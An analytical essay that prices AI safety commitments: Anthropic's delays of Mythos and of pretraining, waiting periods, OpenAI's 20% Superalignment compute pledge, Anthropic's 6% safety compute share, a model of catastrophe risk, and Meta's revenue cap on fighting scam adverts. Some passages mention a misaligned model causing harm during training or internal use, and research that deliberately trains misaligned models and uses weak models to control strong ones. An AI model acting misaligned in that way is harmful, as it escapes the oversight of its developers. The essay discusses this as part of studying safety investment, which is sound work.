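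A trigger based on ability avoids this problem but requires judgement. Anthropic has promised a short waiting period after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Most point updates and fine-tuned versions would presumably not trigger the wait. But because the promise is voluntary, Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier.

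### Why testers get days instead of weeks

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, instead of weeks. The compute bill is probably not the reason, since delaying a release can cost far more. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 works out at $185 million a day. If a new model raises revenue by 10%, each day of delay costs $18.5 million in sales. At that rate, the whole $5 million programme costs less than seven hours of delay, while giving outside testers two more weeks would cost $259 million.

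Testers are in a weak position to ask for those weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

Testing during training would shorten the wait, because less testing would remain when the model is finished. It might also catch harm that a test before launch would miss. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model could do damage while its developer is still training it or trying it out internally.

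### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In the meantime, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic limited the release so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

Amodei lists this delay among choices that were "very costly to us commercially", in a reply to a critic that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). More generally, Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

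The lost revenue can be roughly estimated. Anthropic took in about $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, an average of $10.8 billion every four months. If general release would have raised that by 10%, the four-month delay cost $1.1 billion in sales, less whatever the selected organisations paid. For a model as unusual as Mythos, 10% may be too low, and at 30% the figure would be $3.2 billion. Anthropic's lead over its competitors is harder to value in dollars. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay could use up the whole lead. But Anthropic could still use the model in its own research during that time. This limited the damage to its competitive position, and it also limited how much the delay protected against any harm the model might do inside the company.

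Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. That would change the estimated cost. For instance, if Anthropic had too few chips to offer Mythos to everyone in February, it could not have made all the sales that the estimate counts as lost.

In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). At the second quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion, and with the same 10% assumption, this involuntary delay cost about $255 million. A company that expects such interventions has a selfish reason to be careful, because preventing a ban would offset part of the cost of a voluntary delay.

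None of these sums includes the benefit to people who repaired their software in time, almost all of which falls outside Anthropic.

### Six weeks before the next training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. The company wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

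Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety, while continuing to sell its current models.

The simplest way to price the delay is to count all the revenue that Anthropic takes in over such a period. Six weeks is 42 of the third quarter's 92 days, and 42/92 of $17 billion is about $7.8 billion. This is the wrong sum. The cost of a decision is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it, and customers will go on paying for today's models either way. Anthropic loses only the extra revenue that the better model would have brought in:

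cost = *g* × *R* × *t*

where *g* is the share by which the new model raises revenue, *R* is revenue per day and *t* is the number of days. With *g* at 10%, the result is about $0.8 billion. The answer moves in proportion to *g*, which nobody outside the company knows and which Anthropic itself can only guess. At 1% the delay costs $78 million, and at 30% it costs $2.3 billion.

The better method still counts lost sales without subtracting the cost of the compute needed to serve customers. At the 40% gross margin that Epoch AI cites for 2025, $0.8 billion of lost sales is $0.3 billion of lost gross profit. The method also uses revenue from the wrong months, because the sales will be lost when the new model would have been on the market, some time in 2027. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter for two more quarters, a tenth of six weeks' revenue will be $1.7 billion.

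| What the six weeks cost | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| All revenue in the period | $7.8 billion |
| Gain from a better model, at 10% | $0.8 billion |
| The same gain after serving costs | $0.3 billion |
| The gain at 10%, after two more quarters of growth | $1.7 billion |

The formula also assumes that a delay in starting a training run delays the model's release by the same amount, and that the next model still arrives on its original date. Anthropic may make up some of the lost time. But if every later model also slips by six weeks, the company incurs the cost again with each generation. Anthropic can also use the chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers during the delay, in place of expensive short-term compute, which would reduce the cost.

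The delay may even cost almost nothing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Other readers replied that Anthropic had little to gain from a fake pause and a lot of trust to lose. That makes deception less likely, but it doesn't establish what the company would otherwise have done in November, which every figure in the table depends on.

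Anthropic can afford the $0.8 billion cost. Nolan reported that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the cost is about 0.5% of that. But it is larger than the company's whole operating loss for the third quarter. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed, though the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and many other things could have moved it.

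Amodei measures the delay against Anthropic's lead and calls it "very substantial", because the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12% to 23% of a six- to twelve-month lead over China. Measuring the delay in weeks may understate the loss. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now loses about as much of that progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

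### What the delay achieves

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the path to very powerful AI, estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is probably small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

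At a total cost of $0.8 billion, each day of postponement would cost between $260 million and $390 million, which looks like terrible value if postponement is the only benefit. The main purpose of the delay is to make the next model safer and harder to steal, so its value depends on how much of that work gets done. If 100 people work on safety for six weeks, they contribute about 12 person-years, which would cost $12 million at an assumed $1 million per person-year, a tiny part of the total. If the extra staff are what improves safety, moving them to safety work without delaying the run would be far cheaper. The delay is worth its price only if the safety work has to be finished before training starts. That is plausible for security, since a thief might copy the weights during training, but less obvious for alignment, much of which happens after pretraining.

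A different measure seems better for judging postponement. In the same essay, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help develop future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects of a waiting period, and Gould and Bostock (2026) did so separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

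| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland's figures assume that the waiting period applies throughout the takeoff, the phase in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. If a company waits only after major releases, the effect will be smaller.

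Unlike a late release, a waiting period costs the firm no immediate sales, because customers can use the new model from the first day. The firm gives up only its newest model's help with research. On these estimates, 14-day waits would postpone dangerous capabilities several times as long as the pretraining delay, probably at a lower cost in sales.

Häggström still finds 14 days hopelessly short. If there are six more generations of Claude, the waits would delay research by only 84 days in total, even if all research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

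### Delaying alone or together

A firm that delays a new model alone can lose more than the gain from that model, because its rivals keep releasing theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's.

To see how much depends on rivals, suppose 3 percentage points of the 10% gain come from new uses of AI and the other 7 from customers won from other firms. Suppose also that if Anthropic delays alone, it loses 5% of its revenue to rivals' newer models for six months.

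| Loss to Anthropic | It delays alone | All firms delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New uses that start six weeks late | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Customers not won from rivals | $0.5 billion | none |
| Customers lost to rivals' newer models | $1.7 billion | none |
| Total | about $2.5 billion | about $0.2 billion |

With these invented shares, a joint delay costs Anthropic less than a tenth as much as delaying alone, because its relative position doesn't change and it loses only the business that no developer gets.

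A joint delay costs the economy as a whole more than a delay by one firm, even though it costs each delaying firm less. When one firm delays alone, most of its loss is another firm's gain, and customers who want a better model can buy it from a rival. When every firm delays, nobody can buy the better model, so users bear most of the loss and firms can easily afford the delay. A joint delay also slows the technology more, since no rival carries on as before.

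This explains why people at competing companies can all want a slower pace while none of their employers slows down much. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic still treated most of this as something for the whole industry in its October IPO filing. The pretraining delay a month later went further than the filing.

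Amodei's argument for going first, which he calls the Race to the Top, is that a company that adopts a good practice attracts employees and customers who care about it, and rivals copy the practice to compete for them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. If a delay works the same way, other companies will gradually join it, and the $2.5 billion overstates the cost of delaying alone. But Amodei acknowledges that this influence is strongest for the leading company, and that a delay uses up the lead. Delaying is also harder to copy than publishing a safety report, because a rival gains sales by not delaying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that staying in the lead also draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence,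 which is a bad trade if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

The meaning of "all firms" depends on where one draws the boundary. If only American companies delay, they keep their positions relative to one another but lose some of their lead over Chinese ones. A lead of six to twelve months is long enough for several six-week delays but not for a long slowdown. Whether to attempt a long slowdown is a major disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and believes that careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland writes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to take part. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try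 to negotiate a deal that includes China. If that failed, it would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

### The benefits that arrive late

Delay also withholds benefits, and users who need a better model get nothing in return for waiting. This matters most in medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is likely to become available soon enough.

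About 170,000 people die in the world each day. Suppose that superintelligent AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. The first assumption is very generous to the case against delay. As a rough test, a delay then saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 170,000/8.2 billion, or about 0.002 percentage points, per day of delay.

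| Postponement of superintelligence | Deaths while waiting | Cut in risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 days | 425,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 6 weeks | 7.1 million | 1 in 1,150 |
| 5 years | 310 million | 1 in 26 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic's delay belongs near the first row, although improvements to ordinary products may arrive up to six weeks late. If the delay is too short to matter for dangerous capabilities, it is also too short to seriously hold back the cures that would depend on the same capabilities. Counting future generations would make waiting easier to justify, since a catastrophe would also prevent their lives.

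There may also be ways to get the medical benefits sooner that require giving up less. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and Amodei suggests reforms that could shorten it, such as accepting some AI simulations in place of slow experiments. Saving one year would offset a six-week delay more than eight times over.

The objection is stronger against the long slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants. Under the same generous assumptions, a five-year delay would have to cut the risk by almost four percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the present risk at 1% should refuse, because no delay could reduce it by that much, but someone who puts it at 20% and thinks five years of work would halve it should accept.

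## Shares of computing power promised to safety research

Safety research has no fixed resource requirement. A filter needs a certain amount of compute and a test needs a certain number of specialists, but a lab can always run one more experiment on how to align a future model. The company therefore has to choose an amount, and a share of its compute is a convenient way to state it. The share could be of the compute the company has today, of all the compute it will have later, or only of the compute it uses for research. For one well-known promise, the most generous reading gives safety research forty times as much compute as the least generous.

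### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023. Chips it bought later would raise its total compute without raising the amount promised. The pledge is easy to mistake for a fifth of everything OpenAI would have in those years, because some accounts omit the date limit. The South China Morning Post told readers that the mission would take a fifth of the company's compute, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023)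 quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

Even the fixed amount is unclear. If "compute" means chips, OpenAI promised the use of a fifth of its 2023 chips for four years. If it means a quantity of computation, such as what those chips could do in one year, OpenAI could spread a fifth of that over four years, using 5% of the chips' annual capacity each year. "Secured" is also vague, because a company may have contracts for chips not yet built. Including those could make the total that the fifth is taken from several times larger.

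OpenAI never told the team which reading of the promise was right, according to one of the people who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). That person listed three possible readings: 20% each year, 5% a year, or "1% or 2%" for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The last was hypothetical, not a measurement of what the team received.

### A fixed amount in a company that triples every year

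Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge and three times as much in each following year. The table gives safety's share of each year's compute under four readings of the pledge.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total for safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 units |
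| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 units |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units |

In the top row, OpenAI meets the exact terms of its promise while safety research's share of computing power falls by 96%. Over the four years, safety research gets 20 of 4,000 units, or 0.5%.

The power capacity of OpenAI's chips roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts it at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was about 2% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, the year the pledge runs out. At 12 gigawatts, the example in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, 0.04 gigawatts would be 0.3% of capacity.

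The gap is also large in dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A running share of 20% would cost $10 billion that year, while the top row's third-year share of 0.6% would cost $300 million.

A fixed amount of compute could still be enough if the work of aligning a model hardly depends on its size, as Leike had found with earlier models. But the Superalignment team planned two kinds of work that need more compute as models grow. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human and then scale it up with "vast amounts of compute", and to train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods would catch them. Suppose an experiment has to use the newest model, and the compute it needs starts at 1 unit and triples each year. Then 5 units are enough for five experiments in the first year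 and less than a fifth of one in the fourth.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and between reviews its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one person told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

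Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources thought access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost influence. Another thought the problem had existed from the start. Either way, the team's compute depended on someone powerful arguing for it every quarter, which a clear public promise should have made unnecessary.

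Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that it was still keeping the commitment, and that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. The announcement partly supports this, because it includes the words "we expect many teams to contribute". But in the letter OpenAI also described the purpose as AI safety in general. In the announcement, it had promised the compute to the alignment of superintelligence and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Compute used to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice would therefore count towards the 20% under the letter's wording but not under the announcement's.

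If OpenAI promised the compute to the team, it clearly broke the promise. But under OpenAI's own account of the promise, nobody can show a breach before July 2027. In the example above, the company uses 2,700 units in the fourth year, so it could deliver all 20 promised units in the last three days. A minimum for each quarter would have exposed the shortfall within months.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how the company divides its compute, rather than promising a share to safety research. It also covers how much AI research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI used about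 12%. Anthropic reported compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

R&D compute excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safeguards such as the weapons filters should appear in neither the 6% nor the total it is a share of. The 6% also leaves out salaries, outside testers and the cost of delayed releases.

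Suppose again that Anthropic spends $10 billion a quarter on compute and that half of it goes to R&D. Then 6% of R&D compute is only 3% of all compute, but it comes to $300 million a quarter, or 1.8% of third-quarter revenue. That is $1.2 billion a year, nearly three times the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023.

R&D may take more than half of Anthropic's compute spending. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates from the company's IPO filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all 73% were R&D, safety's 6% would be worth about $440 million a quarter, but some of the 73% must have gone to internal use and free users. The same bound implies that filtering paying customers'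 queries, at Amodei's rate of 5%, would cost at most $135 million a quarter. Filtering free users' queries would add to that, but the total could still be well below the earlier estimate of $250 million.

### Why one week may mislead

A lab's R&D compute rises and falls with its training runs, so the share used for safety research can change even when the safety work stays the same. Suppose safety research uses 6 units a week and other R&D uses 94, a 6% share for safety. If the lab starts a training run that needs another 100 units, the share falls to 3%. If instead a run ends and other R&D drops to 44 units, the share rises to 12%. Anthropic's pretraining delay could raise its safety share in this way, even if Anthropic moved no one to safety work. Tests before a release could also raise the share while they lasted.

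The 6% also depends on what counts as safety. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company therefore had to sort the work by purpose just for this estimate. Some of that work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. If work of this kind used another 6% of R&D compute, an honest employee could report safety's share as 6% or 12%. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log everything their chips do, which would give auditors a way to check such labels.

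Compute is also only one input to safety research. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not directly measure the total effort. For example, if 20% of a lab's researchers work on safety, and each uses a quarter as much compute as each of the lab's other researchers, safety gets only about 6% of R&D compute.

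### Shares and sums can move in opposite directions

Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a fixed 5 units a year for safety research would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to 0.08% in the fourth.

Safety's share can also fall while the amount spent on it rises. Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic had spent half its compute budget on R&D and 20% of that half, or $43 million, on safety. The 6% share in 2026, at $1.2 billion a year, is 28 times as much money. It would then be true both that the company had multiplied its safety spending and that it had cut safety's share by 70%.

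Which argument is better depends on how safety research works. In Leike's scenario of a single lasting solution, the amount of compute matters and a falling share is no cause for alarm. If each generation of models brings new problems that take more compute to study, the share is a better guide. The second view seems more plausible for a lab whose capability research (research that makes models more powerful) keeps speeding up, because safety researchers then have less time to deal with each new model.

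Gan's formula for safety research comes down on the side of shares. It makes the speed of learning depend on safety's share of compute and not on the amount:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

where *s* is safety's share of all the lab's compute, and a speed of 1 is what a 5% share achieves. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns from studying the models it already runs. The rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

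If the formula also holds below 5%, a case Gan does not consider, the fixed pledge in the earlier table would slow learning to very roughly 60% of its first-year speed by the fourth year, when the share is 0.2%. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the 96% fall in the share. If learning depended on the amount of computing power instead of the share, it would not slow.

### Customers or capability research

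A lab that wants more compute for safety must take it from customers or from capability research. Gan's paper examines which to choose by modeling a regulator who divides up one lab's compute during an 18-month takeoff, at the end of which AI outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, while its total compute doubles every six months. That 5% of all compute is about 9% of R&D compute, compared with 6% at Anthropic.

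The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of human control over AI, but has to respect two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab. The danger at any moment is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*)

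Here *h* is the monthly danger from models of the current ability, *k* is the danger from each step to more capable ones, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If safety research gets 5% of computing power, *S* grows fast enough to halve the hazard about every eight months.

Taking compute from customers doesn't change the pace of capability progress, but taking it from capability research does slow progress. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also lengthens the exposure to existing models. If the lab halves its compute for capability research, the takeoff ends only 4.1 months later, because progress depends on the square root of research compute and the total keeps growing.

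A slower pace also makes customers wait, both for better models and for the chips that capability research will release once the takeoff is over. How much the second wait hurts them depends on whether those chips can serve customers, and chips bought for training may be poorly suited to that. Gan compares the two sources for a lab that has already raised safety's share to 14.8% by taking computing power from customers, the most that the 11.5% limit allows at a constant rate.

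| One more unit of safety compute | From customers | From research, if all freed chips can serve customers | From research, if none can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut in total hazard | 3.29 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Services lost (index units) | 39.3 | 66.1 | 37.1 |
| Cut in hazard per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

In both cases, a unit of compute removes 25% more hazard if it is taken from capability research rather than from customers. But if the freed chips can serve customers, who would then receive 95% of all compute, the loss from delay is so large that it is better to take the compute from customers. If customers stay at 45%, it is better to slow research. The break-even customer share, which Gan calls the funding threshold, is 63.5%.

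### From 75% to 51%

In the simulation, keeping safety research at 14.8% of compute throughout the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of that compute early lowers it to 51%, with the same loss of services. This plan starts by giving safety research more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Early research helps more because the knowledge it produces reduces all later danger. It also takes less away from customers, because the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them then.

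If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, and the plan cuts *H* by the same proportion in both cases, just under half.

At this budget, letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. This option matters more if customers can be asked to give up more, because each unit of compute taken from them does more harm than the last. Once the limit on lost services reaches about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking more from customers, even if every freed chip can serve customers.

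The 11.5% loss is a share of the services that customers would receive during the 18 months of the takeoff. As a share of five years of services, the same loss is 0.37%, because most of those services come later, when the lab has far more compute. The loss is also smaller in services than in compute, because Gan assumes that the value of service rises only with the square root of compute. Keeping safety at 14.8% takes away 22% of customers' compute but only 11.5% of the value they receive.

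The extra ten percentage points of compute would cost Anthropic about $1 billion a quarter, more than three times the $300 million estimated above for its current safety research.

### What would change the answer

Gan's threshold depends heavily on facts that outsiders know only roughly. If capability research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute, slowing it slightly delays progress so little that it becomes the better source of extra compute, whatever happens to the freed chips. Anthropic's accounts indicate that at least 73% of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research should supply the extra compute. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If these take up more than nine percentage points, capability research is below 64% and the conclusion no longer follows. Which activity should give up compute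 may therefore depend on whether free users are counted as customers.

Evidence on demand supports Gan's conclusion. Price studies suggest that a 1% price cut raises the use of language models by only a little more than 1% in the short run. In Gan's framework, this means that the value of extra service falls much faster than the square root implies. Taking compute from customers would therefore soon sacrifice a lot of value, so the compute should come from capability research. Customers may respond more strongly to prices over several years, which would weaken this argument. Still, the best evidence in the paper favours slowing capability research, even though the fall from 75% to 51% comes from a simulation in which customers give up all the compute.

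The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between sources. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes how productive safety research is, choosing a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another of that group's judgements. The 51% depends on this assumption, so it is not evidence that safety research is that productive.

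Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. Without that assumption, the results are much worse. In one variant where danger continues after the takeoff, a constant-share rule with the same 11.5% limit leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Continuing danger barely changes the funding threshold, so the advice about where to find the compute can still hold even if the forecast is wrong.

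In ten of the 13 variants that Gan tried, a regulator who had to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works did almost as well as one who knew, with a difference of at most 0.15 percentage points at this budget. In the other three, safety research also speeds up capability research, and the difference reached 5.9 points when freed chips could serve customers. A company therefore has little reason to put off promising a share because it is unsure whether the research will succeed, but more reason if it is unsure whether the research will also make models more powerful.

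## Meta's limit on revenue lost to fighting fraudulent adverts

In early 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, barred the team that vets suspicious advertisers from taking any action that might cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. This set a maximum for safety work, whereas a promised share of compute sets a minimum. The news agency Reuters found the limit in Meta's internal documents, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles that followed. The safeguard is software that scores advertisers for fraud. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's record of harm from AI, classes this software as an AI system.

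### When Meta bans an advertiser

Businesses buy adverts on Meta's platforms through automated auctions. Before an auction, Meta's software estimates the chance that a bidder is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if the estimate is at least 95%. Below that level, Meta lets likely scammers bid but makes them pay more to win, which it calls a penalty bid.

The threshold implies a judgement about two kinds of mistake. Suppose that banning an honest advertiser does harm *B* and leaving a fraudulent one alone does harm *L*. If the chance of fraud is *p*, a ban does less expected harm than inaction when

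*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

A threshold of 95% is right only if *B* is 19 times *L*, so that one wrongful ban is as bad as 19 missed frauds. If the estimates are accurate, about 80 of every 100 advertisers with an estimated 80% chance of fraud are frauds. Meta bans none of the 100, but charges them all the penalty.

Doubt about which advertisers are guilty doesn't fully explain Meta's leniency. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. Big spenders get more mistaken flags because they run more adverts, but they also bring in more money.

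A penalty bid costs Meta much less revenue than a ban. If the penalty raises the price of an advert by 25% and cuts the number sold by 20%, Meta's income from the penalised advertisers stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that in tests of the penalty, scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly. A team with a limit on lost revenue therefore has a reason to choose the penalty even where a ban would protect users better.

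### Was it really a limit?

The 0.15% limit comes from a February 2025 document and applied to the first half of that year. Meta's revenue in that period was $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and added that the limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked "benign" adverts by mistake.

Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but Fortune (2025) described it as the most revenue Meta was willing to give up. Santa Clara County, California, alleges the same in a lawsuit, according to the Miami Herald.

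Other figures in the documents partly support Stone's reply. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been earning it $67 million a month, so losing two months of that income would have reached the limit. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, or nearly 19 times the limit. But the manager's instruction is hard to read as a mere forecast. The most likely explanation is that the team had a budget that it took seriously but could exceed with its superiors' permission.

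Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Neither figure shows how many scam adverts remained. Users may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the about 100,000 valid reports of fraudsters' messages it received each week. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* therefore questions how much a fall in reports is worth celebrating.

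### The same $135 million as a share of fraud

Measuring the limit as a share of Meta's income from fraudulent adverts gives a better idea of how much fraud the team could stop. The limit looks tiny as a share of total revenue, but that figure is of little use for estimating this.

| Denominator | Amount in half a year | $135 million as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue, first half of 2025 | $90 billion | 0.15% |
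| Sales to advertisers in China | $9.2 billion | 1.5% |
| All adverts for scams and banned goods | $8 billion | 1.7% |
| Higher-risk scam adverts | $3.5 billion | 3.9% |

The last three amounts are half of annual figures for 2024. Higher-risk adverts are those with clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly an eighth of a cent per view. On these estimates, the limit equals one week's income from these adverts.

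Several corrections are possible, and some favour Meta:

- **Different years.** Meta's revenue grew by about 22% from 2024 to 2025. If income from higher-risk adverts grew as fast, the limit was 3.2% of it.
- **Overcounting.** Stone called the estimate behind the $16 billion projected for all scam and banned-goods adverts "rough and overly-inclusive" but gave no better one. If the true figure was half as large, the limit was 3.4% of it instead of 1.7%.
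- **Honest advertisers.** If a fifth of the blocked income came from adverts that broke no rules, only $108 million was left for stopping fraud, or 3.1% of the income from higher-risk adverts.
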